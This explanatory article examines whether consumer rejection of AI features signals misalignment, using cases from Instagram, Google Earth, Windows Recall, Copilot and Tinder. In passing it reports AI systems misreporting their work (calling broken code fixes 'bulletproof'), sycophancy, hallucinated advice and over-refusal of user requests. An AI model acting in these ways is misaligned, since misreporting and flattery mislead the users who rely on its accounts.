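# Consumer rejection of AI features as feedback on alignment

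## What rejecting an AI feature means and what it could reveal

Consumers reject AI features when they ignore them, switch them off, cancel subscriptions over them, complain about them or sometimes campaign against them. An AI feature is a function based on an AI model that a company builds into a product or sells as a product in its own right, such as a summary at the top of an inbox, an assistant button in a messaging app, an image tool or a whole chatbot. Rejection is relevant to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want them to, because it may be a sign that a product works against its users, though it may also reflect only dislike.

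Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, shows a shortcut to Google's AI assistant, Gemini, just above the button that starts a chat. *I hate having Gemini in Google Messages* (Ellis, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, explains how to hide the shortcut with a switch in the app's settings. A person might do this because Gemini gave them wrong answers, because they never asked for the shortcut and want the space back, because they worry about what the assistant reads, or because they want no AI on their phone at all.

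Ellis's reasons are mixed. She objects that nobody asked for the button. She wants Gemini to read her calendar, but Google offers that only in a bundle that also gives it access to her email and documents, and she resents the unprompted summaries of her correspondence that Gemini then writes. She does not complain of wrong answers. Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life* (October 2026) quotes a member of the British consumer body Which? who asked the technical support desk, "I don't want anything to do with AI. How can I remove it?" If both of them hid the same button, a count of hidden buttons would not show that their reasons differed.

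### What counts as rejection

Rejection means any refusal of an AI feature that a company has deployed. Consumers can leave the feature unused, hide it, switch it off, cancel the product, complain or join an organised boycott.

Leaving a feature unused is the hardest of these to interpret, because much non-use is not refusal. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), about 40% of the 373 people who did not use AI chatbots did not know that chatbots existed or could not work them; the other 60% stayed away by preference or because they saw no use for them. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used chatbots and found that many wanted to learn but had nobody to teach them. Both studies concern chatbots that people have to seek out. A button in a familiar app is harder to overlook,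 so ignorance probably explains less of its non-use, though some users will not have noticed it.

Using an AI feature does not prove that someone accepts it. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) describes professional illustrators and designers who tried to abstain from generative AI as a form of resistance, while employers and the makers of their software pressed them to use it. Some had to give in, and they would look like adopters in a usage log.

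Rejecting an AI feature can also be either resistance or refusal. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) takes up this distinction from the anthropologist Carole McGranahan. She reserves "resistance" for a subordinate who pushes back against a superior power, and uses "refusal" for treating the two sides as equals and taking the engagement elsewhere. Someone who petitions Google to remove a feature is resisting and trying to tell Google something, while someone who quietly moves to another search engine is refusing without trying to tell Google anything.

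### Alignment in a consumer product

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples and from scores that training assigns to its answers, rather than from instructions developers write line by line. What it learns can differ from what anyone intended. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, defined an aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do."

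"What you want" is ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) pointed out that aligning an AI with a person's instructions is a significantly different goal from aligning it with their intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Suppose a phone summarises a long message from a school. The parent's instruction was to summarise the message, and their intention was to find out whether it needs a reply. Their revealed preference, which an observer infers from behaviour, is for summaries, because they tap on them. Their interest is in meeting the deadline mentioned in the last paragraph. A summary that leaves out the deadline follows the instruction, and the parent may well tap on it.

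*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2024) concludes that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since people click on things that do them no good, often with poor information. The argument is about clicks, but it applies equally to refusals, because switching a feature off also reveals a preference, and a person can switch off something that would have served them well.

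Three terms distinguish what users may be objecting to when they reject an AI feature. The first, a behaviour fault, means that the feature acts against what its users want on reflection, or against what its developer says it should do. This is misalignment in the narrow sense. The most common example is hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a user survey of chat assistants, found that hallucination and censorship were the two leading themes among 170 comments about frustrations. The ranking is rough because the researchers did not check whether independent coders would sort the comments the same way. Censorship is less clearly a behaviour fault, because a model that declines a request may be doing what its developer intends. Such a refusal is a behaviour fault only if users would still want the answer after hearing the developer's reasons.

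Christiano's definition is stricter than this. In his sense, an assistant that honestly tries to do what its user wants and gets it wrong is incompetent but still aligned. Users, however, can see only what a model does, not what it is trying to do. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), twelve people kept diaries of misaligned responses. One recorded that ChatGPT described its repairs to a piece of code as "bulletproofs" when they did not work. That entry doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of skill or a habit of overselling, so the term "behaviour fault" covers both.

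A deployment fault exists when a feature works as designed but the company imposes it, takes data for it or lets it affect people without their agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, includes two such complaints, neither of them about a model's output. One user learned only afterwards of a partnership between an AI company and a platform, and was "completely horrified" to find the setting on by default. Another wanted to keep private messages out of AI training, but the company first demanded screenshots proving that its models held the user's personal information.

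*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) gives examples of such design choices. It draws on 90 screenshots and descriptions of recent AI-related changes in 53 programs and apps, collected over four months. Snapchat kept its assistant pinned above users' conversations with no way to remove it, and X users had to go through five steps to keep their data out of AI training. The material came from the researchers' own apps, their acquaintances and open calls online. Because it is not a representative sample, the paper gives no percentages, and the collection can't show how common these design choices are.

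Finally, taste is a dislike that would remain even if every behaviour fault and deployment fault were fixed. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for personal advice, concludes that some participants simply dislike AI and that better design or stronger safeguards would probably not change their minds. But the participant used to illustrate this had also voiced a concern about AI sentience. A person can have both a plain dislike and a considered objection, and until the faults are fixed, no one can tell from the refusal alone which would remain.

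Companies should take it seriously when users reject an AI feature as a matter of taste, but this calls for a different response than when users reject it because its answers are wrong. In June 2026 Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, announced a browser extension that removes AI answers from Bing, saying that "not everyone wants AI for everything", as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search*. An off switch is enough for users who dislike AI, but if the answers are wrong, people who don't use the switch will keep reading them.

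### Is an unwanted button misalignment?

Writers disagree about whether a deployment fault can count as an alignment problem, and Gabriel and Keeling say it can. They treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and they consider an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them to another's detriment. Their examples include an assistant that benefits the developer to the user's detriment.

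Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, builds on that case by arguing that developers choose every trait of an assistant and can revise it, so alignment work confined to the AI's behaviour leaves out those choices. Lange would hold developers to the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who exercises judgement over another person's interests: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer could breach these duties without harming anyone. However, the argument depends on reliance that develops over weeks or months of use, and a person who hides a button on the first day has not come to rely on anything. It fits the long-standing user of a companion app much better than the reluctant user of a messaging app.

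Christiano prefers the narrow meaning of "alignment," which covers only what the AI is trying to do, because a broader meaning would include problems that are less urgent and need different techniques. This argument has some merit, since developers cannot move a button by retraining the model or stop the model from inventing sources by changing a default setting.

Gemini writes email summaries before Ellis has asked for any. If the summaries are accurate, someone who uses the narrow meaning finds no misalignment, only a setting that Google chose. Gabriel and Keeling hold that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user, when the user asks for it and in the way the user expects. An unrequested summary fails that test even if it is accurate. The two sides would agree on every fact about the summary and on who could change it, but disagree about whether to call it misalignment.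 For a developer trying to learn from a refusal, it is more useful to know whether the fault lies in the behaviour or in the deployment, because the repairs are different.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how dissatisfied customers inform a firm. When a product gets worse, customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can tell the firm or anyone who will listen what is wrong, which he called voice.

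Exit is easy to count, and it puts pressure on a firm by costing it money, but it doesn't show why users left. The two leading frustrations in *Beyond Benchmarks* are assistants that invent facts and assistants that refuse too many questions. A user who leaves over either one lowers the user count by the same amount. *Beyond Benchmarks* treats the two complaints as opposite sides of an engineering trade-off, so a developer who guessed wrong about the reason could make the product worse for the people who left.

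Voice, or complaining, can tell a company why customers are dissatisfied. But complaining takes time and rarely benefits the person enough to justify the effort, and any improvement also benefits customers who kept quiet. Hirschman expected voice to matter most where customers have nowhere else to go. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, examined complaints about local telephone service and found considerable support for his conjecture, although the link between complaints and competition is ambiguous in their own theoretical model.

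In Hirschman's account, a firm can learn from either response only if it has some alert customers who react and some inert ones who stay and pay while it fixes the problem. If everyone left at the first decline in quality, the firm would collapse before it could repair anything, and if no one reacted, it would never learn of the problem. Loyalty helps because it delays exit and gives people a motive to speak up.

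AI features complicate this scheme because they usually come inside a larger product. A person can leave the feature and keep the product, as Ellis did with the button in Google Messages, and then the firm loses no revenue and feels little pressure. The firm can also remove that option. Raicu, in *From "Surprise and Delight" to "Startle and Dismay"*, noted in August 2025 that Google described the AI summaries in its search results as a core feature that users could not turn off, though they could filter them out after each search. The only full exit was to switch to another search engine, which Ellis did, partly for this reason. She also used voice by writing an article, but she addressed it to other users. Political scientists call this horizontal voice, as opposed to the vertical voice of a complaint sent to those in charge, and a company learns of it only by looking for it.

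Some reactions are neither exit nor voice. For example, a user might keep Gemini on for the calendar and resent it every day without leaving or complaining. *Extending the Hirschman Model* adds retaliation, grudge-holding and avoidance, drawn from stories consumers tell about bad purchases.

### A channel that nobody designed

Rejection is an informal source of evidence. Companies add off switches to give people a choice or to placate them, not to measure alignment. Nobody draws a representative sample of those who refuse or asks them a standard question. When people refuse an ordinary AI button in a messaging app, nobody has a general duty to study the refusals for signs of a fault in the model. The social psychologist Martin Bauer has compared resistance to new technology to pain, which draws attention to a problem without identifying its cause, but a company can fail to notice the resistance.

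Zhou and colleagues observe that language model developers rely on interaction logs, preference data and user studies, which come mostly from people who already use the product. They report that only 5% of American online workers who do paid research tasks had never used a chatbot, whereas 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. People who have stopped using the product are largely missing from such data. Those who remain also have blind spots, including a liking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

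Rejection carries usable information if people reject features with a behaviour fault or a deployment fault noticeably more often than features without one, even if the rejection doesn't show what is wrong. If they reject sound features just as often, any wave of complaints may be a false alarm, and a developer who withdraws features in response will remove some that served people well.

It can also be unclear who should act on a rejection. The lab that trained a model is often a different company from the deployer that put it into an app, and only the deployer sees users turn the feature off. The deployer can change a bad default within a week, but if the cause lies in the model, the deployer has to recognise this and tell the lab, which may never have heard from the user. Lange would assign the duty to whoever controls the choice the user rejected, and to both companies if they share control,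 but someone first has to find out which choice that was.

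## AI features withdrawn or cut back after public objection

When a company withdraws an AI feature, outsiders can see both what people objected to and how the company responded. They can learn more about the kind of fault from the fix objectors asked for, and from whether anyone caught the feature breaking the company's own promises, than from the volume of protest.

### Meta's Instagram image tool

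On 7 July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, inside its assistant, Meta AI. One function let people type the @ name of a public Instagram account and get an AI picture of its owner. Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) suggested birthday cards, group trip memes and playful edits between friends. But the function worked on any adult's public account, even a stranger's, and Meta did not notify the person in the picture, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported.

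Meta included public accounts by default. To opt out, owners had to find a setting called "Sharing and Reuse", which was only in the mobile app. Some people who looked for it on launch day could not find it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026), and opting out did not affect pictures that strangers had already made.

The objections to Meta's AI image feature were about consent. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to obtain documented consent from each person first. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out, and told Meta that anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable, as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey of Reuters reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.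 Meta pointed to its protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, but these did not address the lack of consent.

Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reported that the function lasted a week, while PYMNTS reported three days. The three-day figure matches the timestamps on Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), which Meta published at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July and updated with a withdrawal notice at 3:45 p.m. on 10 July.

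Meta said in the notice that it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but added, "We've heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark." Meta removed only the @-mention function. Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* reported that the other new image tools stayed.

The best evidence that this is a deployment fault is that CAA and SAG-AFTRA both proposed advance consent as the remedy, which Meta could have required by changing a default setting, without changing the model. Some objectors might have opposed an opt-in version too. After the withdrawal, a union spokesperson called it unwise to offer any feature that encouraged people to make replicas of others without consent.

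Many of the people who objected could have done so without ever using Meta AI, because they could still appear in its pictures. Meta therefore could not have found this complaint by counting how many people tried the tool and stopped using it.

### Google Earth's image generator

Three weeks later, on 30 July, Google added a "create image" button for users worldwide to the web version of Google Earth, its atlas of satellite and aerial pictures. A user zoomed in on a place, clicked the button and described a change, and Google's image model, Nano Banana 2, redrew the view. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested putting a lakefront cabin on an empty lot and showing Pompeii as it looked in the year 78. Google imposed very little on users, because the model generated nothing until someone clicked, and the help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana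 (Experimental)*, labelled the feature experimental.

The protest against Google's AI satellite image tool came from people who had no wish to use it. Journalists and open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material, rely on satellite pictures to check reports from places they cannot visit, partly because such pictures have been hard to fake. One of them, Henk van Ess, asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's reporters then used it to make pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media made one of a blast crater in Los Angeles, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI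 generation tools* (2026).

Google at first defended the feature, saying that it prevented "image creation on harmful topics" and that every image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's own tools can detect. On 31 July, less than a day after the launch, Google withdrew the button while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It said that mapping professionals had used the feature for various useful purposes, but other people had shared screenshots of images that appeared to violate its policies.

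Google said that the tool blocked harmful topics, but testers found within hours that it often did not. This fault in the tool's behaviour may be hard to repair because a planner, a teacher and a propagandist could all type the same request for a flooded building, and the model receives only the request.

Van Ess also raised an objection that better filters would not address. An official confronted with a genuine photograph of an atrocity can now dismiss it as AI, he wrote, and for that "He needs everyone to know the tool exists", as Hong (2026) reported in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*. He was objecting to putting an image generator inside a product that people use to check whether pictures are true. The harm would fall on people who never agreed to it, so it counts as a deployment fault. Google replied that generated images never appeared in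 other users' main Google Earth view. That is a good answer to the fear that fakes would contaminate the atlas, but it does little for an investigator whose genuine evidence people no longer believe.

Withdrawing the feature made satellite pictures slightly harder to fake, but it is uncertain how much this achieved, because people could already fake them without it. Earlier in 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media carried a fake picture of damage to an American base in Bahrain, apparently made from Google Earth imagery with Google's AI. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the new feature was "just streamlining the process".

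Google did not immediately answer when Hong asked whether the feature would return. The Google Earth release notes (Google, 2026), which run to 30 November, don't list a return. This is weak evidence, though, because they don't list the launch or the withdrawal in July either.

### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Windows Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers. Recall takes periodic snapshots of the screen, and an AI model on the computer analyses them so the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release a preview on 18 June and stressed that the snapshots would never leave the machine.

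People objected to the security and privacy of Windows Recall before any customer had it. Recall photographs the screen, so it would also capture private messages and bank details, and a searchable archive of them would be valuable to anyone who broke into the computer. *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) set out Microsoft's first concessions. Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. Users would have to prove their presence through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN, before they could search their snapshots, and Microsoft encrypted the search index. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft postponed the preview and sent it first to volunteer testers, the Windows Insiders.

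Microsoft made Windows Recall generally available on 25 April 2025, ten months late. By then it was opt-in and owners could remove it completely, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Microsoft did not say how many people turned it on. Windows Central's *You won* cites unnamed sources who said Microsoft believed Windows Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name.

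In October 2026, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* described a possible successor, an app in testing called Context Vault. It takes no automatic screenshots, and users have to install it themselves and add each item by hand. Early reactions were still rather negative, and one person wrote that they had "never in my life wanted a tool like Recall".

Over two years, Microsoft turned Windows Recall off by default, encrypted its index and, in a test version, removed automatic capture, but some people still objected. The original complaint was about a deployment fault, because Recall worked as designed and people objected to the data it collected and to its being on by default. The remaining objections look more like taste, though someone who no longer trusts Microsoft with a record of their screen might use the same words, and that lost trust is a consequence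 of the original fault. People who comment on a technology site in the first few days are also an unusual group, and may not be the same people who objected in 2024.

### Copilot buttons in Windows 11

Microsoft's other retreat in Windows was slower and less complete. Over about a year, it had added buttons for its assistant, Copilot, to the small programs that come with Windows 11, including Notepad and File Explorer, where they appeared by default. Windows Central described users who found the buttons poorly made or unnecessary. The irritation peaked in November 2025, when Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, posted that Windows would become an "agentic" operating system, in which AI carries out tasks for the user. Thousands of people replied, most of them to reject the plan.

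THE Journal's *Microsoft Scales Back Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) described months of criticism in which users complained about both unwanted AI and faulty updates, and felt that Microsoft was neglecting Windows itself. Someone whose computer has just restarted unexpectedly is likely to have less patience with a new Copilot button, so it is hard to say how much of the protest was about AI.

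Davuluri responded on 20 March 2026 in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality*, writing that the company was "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. This was one of seven items. The first was a taskbar that users could move to the side or top of the screen, and others dealt with updates and the speed of File Explorer. He did not say that Copilot had given bad answers or that Microsoft had been wrong to add it.

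The changes that followed varied by program. According to Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026), by 1 May the company had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos, but in Notepad it had only replaced the Copilot icon with the label "Writing Tools". It had also made Widgets, the news and weather panel, quieter by default, though the update did not mention removing Copilot there. On 31 July, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) said that many of the improvements promised in March would begin reaching more Windows 11 computers in the autumn.

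Users who disliked the Copilot brand, or didn't know what the icon did, may be content with the new label in Notepad. Users who want no AI in a plain text editor still have it, under a name that is easier to overlook. Complaints would probably fall in both groups, so Microsoft could not tell from the drop which group it had satisfied.

Copilot is a mixed case. Adding buttons to programs where people had not asked for them is a deployment fault, like those Beignon and colleagues collected in their screenshots. Much of the remaining objection may be a matter of taste. Windows Central's remark about poor implementation may also point to behaviour faults, but nobody in this dispute documented Copilot acting against its users the way van Ess documented what Google Earth would draw.

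### Tinder's photo edits

The dating app Tinder introduced Photo Enhance, a tool that used AI to retouch profile pictures. It processed some users' existing profile photos without being asked. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues* reports that Jeni Rubin logged in after a month away and found a notification about the tool and an edited picture of herself. "Those are not my teeth," she said in a television interview, and she also objected that Tinder had made the edit automatically.

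Tinder had promised to check automatically that the retouched photo "still looks like you". *When AI Tries to Improve Us*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, gives two figures from internal tests that Tinder used to defend the rollout: more than 90% of users who received an enhanced picture kept it, and fewer than 0.5% flagged the result as inaccurate. Tinder paused the feature anyway while it reviewed the automated edits and worked on its safeguards. The evidence for the pause comes from the trade press, but two publications report it independently, and one includes Tinder's defence.

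Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the protest was a false alarm. People keep an automatic edit by doing nothing, so the 90% can include those who never noticed it or never opened the app. Rubin would have counted as a satisfied user for as long as she stayed away. The 0.5% includes only people who saw the change, minded it and found out how to report it. Even taken at face value, a rate just under 0.5% would mean that almost 5,000 people in every million have a dating profile picture they say is inaccurate.

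Rubin's complaint describes two faults. A picture with someone else's teeth breaks Tinder's own promise of likeness, which is a behaviour fault, at least in her case. Editing her profile while she was away is a deployment fault, even if the result had been perfect. Asking her first would have fixed the second fault and limited the harm of the first, because she could have rejected the picture before anyone else saw it.

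### Google's AI Overviews, a feature that stayed

Google changed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, after public objection but did not withdraw them. Soon after the feature launched for American users in May 2024, people shared screenshots of summaries that recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating a small rock each day for health. At the end of May, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, acknowledged on the company's blog that some summaries had been odd, inaccurate or unhelpful, but said that some of the screenshots were fake. The model had treated a satirical article and joking forum posts as factual. Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and of advice from forums.

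The advice to eat rocks in Google's AI Overviews was a clearer behaviour fault than anything in the Instagram case. Yet Meta removed its feature in three days, while AI Overviews grew. In July 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users.

That figure reflects how many people the summaries reach much more than how many want them. As Raicu noted, users cannot switch the summaries off, so anyone who gets one in a search can be counted as a user, including people who scroll past it in annoyance. Many of the 2 billion surely find the summaries useful, but the figure would be much the same if a quarter of them did not, so it is poor evidence that Google has answered the objections.

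The two cases also show that a company's decision to withdraw a feature does not indicate how serious the fault was. Meta removed one function from a large release and lost little by it. Google had rebuilt its main product around the summaries, and it could fix the worst answers without removing the feature. What each company stood to lose by withdrawing probably explains the difference better than the strength of the complaints does, though neither company has published its reasoning.

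### Why withdrawals are a biased sample

All of these cases are known because reporters wrote about them, and reporters cover withdrawals because they make a story. Stan's headline about features that large companies have to "yank days later" fairly describes the Instagram and Google Earth tools, but it would be badly misleading as a description of AI features in general. After most AI features launch, people use them or ignore them, and nothing newsworthy happens.

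Features that were quietly abandoned are missing for the same reason. A company can drop an AI feature that few people used without announcing it, and official records may not show the withdrawal. A researcher listing withdrawn features from Google Earth's release notes would miss the most famous one. TechRadar's readers know of Context Vault only because another website, Windows Latest, discovered it during testing. If Microsoft drops the app before release, hardly anyone will have rejected it or will hear why it was dropped.

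To infer a fault from rejection, a developer needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often protest occurs when a feature has a fault than when it has none. Suppose that companies launch 1,000 AI features in a year and that 100 of them have a behaviour fault or a deployment fault. If loud protest meets 10 of the faulty features and 9 of the 900 sound ones, the rates are 10% and 1%, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a protest is a strong reason to investigate. If protest instead meets 10 of the faulty features and 90 of the sound ones, both rates are 10%, the ratio is 1, and a protest carries no information about faults.

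Two hypothetical worlds each have 100 faulty AI features, 10 of which drew protest. People also protested against 9 sound features in one world and 90 in the other. If companies withdraw only the 10 faulty features that drew protest, and the press reports only withdrawals, readers in both worlds see the same 10 stories, and the protesters are right in all of them. The stories leave out the sound features that drew protest and the 90 faulty ones that did not. A collection of withdrawals, however long, therefore cannot show how much more likely faulty features are to draw protest than sound ones (the likelihood ratio). It can show that rejection sometimes points to a real fault, and what kind of fault.

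Including AI Overviews makes this set of cases slightly more balanced, because the feature was faulty but stayed in use. A fully balanced set would also need sound features that people protested and faulty ones that they liked. Faulty features that people like rarely cause a scandal, though the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is an exception.

Prominent objectors also get more news coverage. Within days of the launch, a union, a talent agency and an Emmy-winning actor had objected. Neal Shah, who runs a caregiving company, told Fox Business that advertisers on Meta's platforms had used AI to make him appear to endorse supplements for dementia. He said he had reported the advertisements to Meta repeatedly and that they stayed up. He identified the fault, the victims and the remedy, so his complaint was more informative than most posts about the @-mention function, but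 it had less pressure behind it.

### Which kind of fault each case shows

The evidence is strongest in cases like Google Earth and Instagram, where a tester reproduced the problem or the objectors said what remedy they wanted. It is weakest for the Copilot buttons, because the complaints were broad and Microsoft changed many things at once.

| Case | Outcome | Class | Evidence for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
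| Instagram @-mention images | Meta removed the function after three days | Deployment fault | Public accounts were in by default and Meta sent no notice; CAA and SAG-AFTRA asked for consent in advance, not for better pictures |
| Google Earth image generation | Google withdrew it in less than a day | Mixed: behaviour fault and deployment fault | Google said it blocked harmful topics, but van Ess, NPR and Cox all obtained fake disasters or attacks; van Ess also objected to the tool's presence in a product people use for verification |
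| Windows Recall | Microsoft postponed it by ten months, then released it as opt-in | Deployment fault, perhaps with some taste | Microsoft answered the objections with a new default, encryption and sign-in checks; some people also dislike a successor without automatic capture |
| Copilot buttons in Windows 11 | Microsoft removed some and relabelled one | Mixed: deployment fault and taste | Users objected to buttons they had not asked for, alongside complaints about updates; no tests showed harmful answers |
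| Tinder Photo Enhance | Tinder paused it | Mixed: behaviour fault and deployment fault | Rubin did not recognise her own teeth, despite a promised likeness check; Tinder edited existing photos automatically |
| Google's AI Overviews | Google repaired and kept them | Mixed: behaviour fault and deployment fault | Google acknowledged inaccurate summaries, and users cannot switch the feature off |

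## Why people reject AI features

Few refusals of an AI feature make the news the way the protests against Meta's and Google's image tools did. Someone passes over a television because the box says "AI", or gives an app one star, and nobody asks why. The reason matters to a developer because only some reasons concern the product itself. Experiments that change only a product's description show how much rejection can occur before anyone has used the product.

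### Reactions to the word "AI"

In 2024 Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published experiments in the Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management on how the term "artificial intelligence" in product descriptions affects people's willingness to buy. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the term. The people who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that more than 1,000 American adults took part and that the result was the same in all eight categories of products and services.

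The researchers attributed the drop to lower "emotional trust", a gut feeling of confidence in the product. The drop was larger for purchases that people consider risky. According to Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?*, mentioning AI put people off cars and tools for diagnosing illness more than it put them off vacuum cleaners and customer service.

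Accounts of the work differ on what the comparison group read. The university describes a text that left the term out. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’* that Gursoy said the contrast was between "AI-powered" and "high tech", and Electronic Specifier gives "new technology" as the alternative for the television. "High tech" is also a term of praise, so a test against it shows only that "AI" is less attractive, whereas a test against no term shows that "AI" itself puts people off. Rogelberg also gives a figure of about 200 participants, which may refer to a single experiment. The accounts are good evidence that the word put people off in 2024, but they are poor evidence of how much it mattered because none of them gives the size of the fall in willingness to buy.

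Nobody in the experiment used the television, so this reaction can't have been a response to its behaviour. The television had given no wrong answers and collected no one's data, so the refusals weren't evidence of a fault in it.

People who reject an AI feature they haven't tried may still have a sensible reason. Someone whose last three AI features misheard them or invented facts has some reason to expect the same of a fourth. Their refusal is then evidence about the features they have already used, and almost none about the new one. Gursoy offered Rogelberg several other explanations, including worry about personal data, fear for jobs and a threat to human identity ("Nothing's supposed to be more intelligent than us"). He also said that many people cannot see why a coffee maker needs AI. An experiment that only changes a word in a product description cannot distinguish between these explanations,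 since each of them predicts the same drop in interest.

A label effect, whatever its cause, makes rejection weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose that 20% of users switch off a faulty feature and 2% switch off a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the word "AI" on the button drives away a further 10% of users in both cases, the rates rise to 30% and 12%, and the ratio falls to 2.5. More users now switch off the faulty feature, but its developer has less reason to conclude that it is faulty.

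Later experiments suggest that the AI label does not always repel people. *Creative destruction* (2026) found that telling buyers in an experimental market for games whether a human or an AI had designed a game did not change what they would pay. They still preferred the AI's games even when the researchers stressed that no human had helped to produce them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people read about companies that used either an AI or a human to check their compliance with moral standards. People were more willing to buy from the companies that used the AI, with average scores of 5.14 against 4.64 for one type of product and 4.86 against 4.48 for a type with more obvious moral risks. They may like an AI inspector because they don't expect it to take bribes or do favours, but that would give them little reason to want AI in a television.

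The AI label can also raise users' expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a task when they believed AI was assisting them, but they did not perform better or find the system easier to use. Advertising AI may therefore attract some users who later leave disappointed, even though the feature works no worse than it would without the label.

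The experiments differ too much to show whether attitudes to the word have softened since 2024. The television study asked about an imaginary purchase, while the buyers in *Creative destruction* priced real games. A label probably matters most when people have little else to go on. If so, it affects whether people try a feature more than whether they keep using it, and rejecting it on the first day is weaker evidence of a fault than rejecting it after a month.

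Cicek advised marketers to describe a product's benefits and avoid AI buzzwords, but a company that goes further and denies using AI takes a risk. In *AI-washing* (2025), participants learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it actually did. Willingness to buy averaged 1.95 when the company had falsely denied using AI and 3.06 when its denial was true. Falsely claiming to use AI had no significant effect. These participants were reacting to the company's conduct rather than to the term "AI". Someone who rejects a feature after discovering that a company hid its use of AI has found a fault in how the feature was deployed.

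### What people complain about after use

App reviews come from people who have usually tried the product. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed 1,484,633 reviews of 422 popular free apps from Apple's and Google's stores, covering January 2024 to January 2025. Of these apps, 200 had AI features. Software searched the reviews for 74 terms, such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply", and found 176,658 that mentioned AI. It then compared the wording of those reviews with lists of words and phrases for eight kinds of concern and eight kinds of benefit.

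Of the reviews that mentioned AI, 32.1% contained a concern and 45.3% a benefit. The table breaks down the concerns. Kraishan did not sort them by type of fault, so the right-hand column is an interpretation based on the category names.

| Complaint | Share of reviews with a concern | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data | 34.8% | Deployment fault, where the app takes data without agreement |
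| Accuracy and errors | 22.1% | Behaviour fault |
| Cost and subscriptions | 18.9% | Often no fault; a deployment fault if people must pay for AI they don't want |
| Complexity and usability | 11.3% | Unclear |
| Technical performance | 8.7% | Behaviour fault, though perhaps in the app and not in the model |
| Ethics and bias | 3.1% | Behaviour fault or deployment fault |
| Overreliance | 0.8% | Unclear |
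| Fakeness | 0.3% | Behaviour fault or taste |

On these figures, privacy complaints are more common than complaints about wrong answers. A developer who treated every complaint as evidence about the model would misread many of them. Price complaints fit none of the three classes well, because someone who finds a subscription too expensive might like the same feature at half the price. They also came with the lowest ratings, averaging 1.97 stars out of five, so a low rating is not reliable evidence of bad model behaviour.

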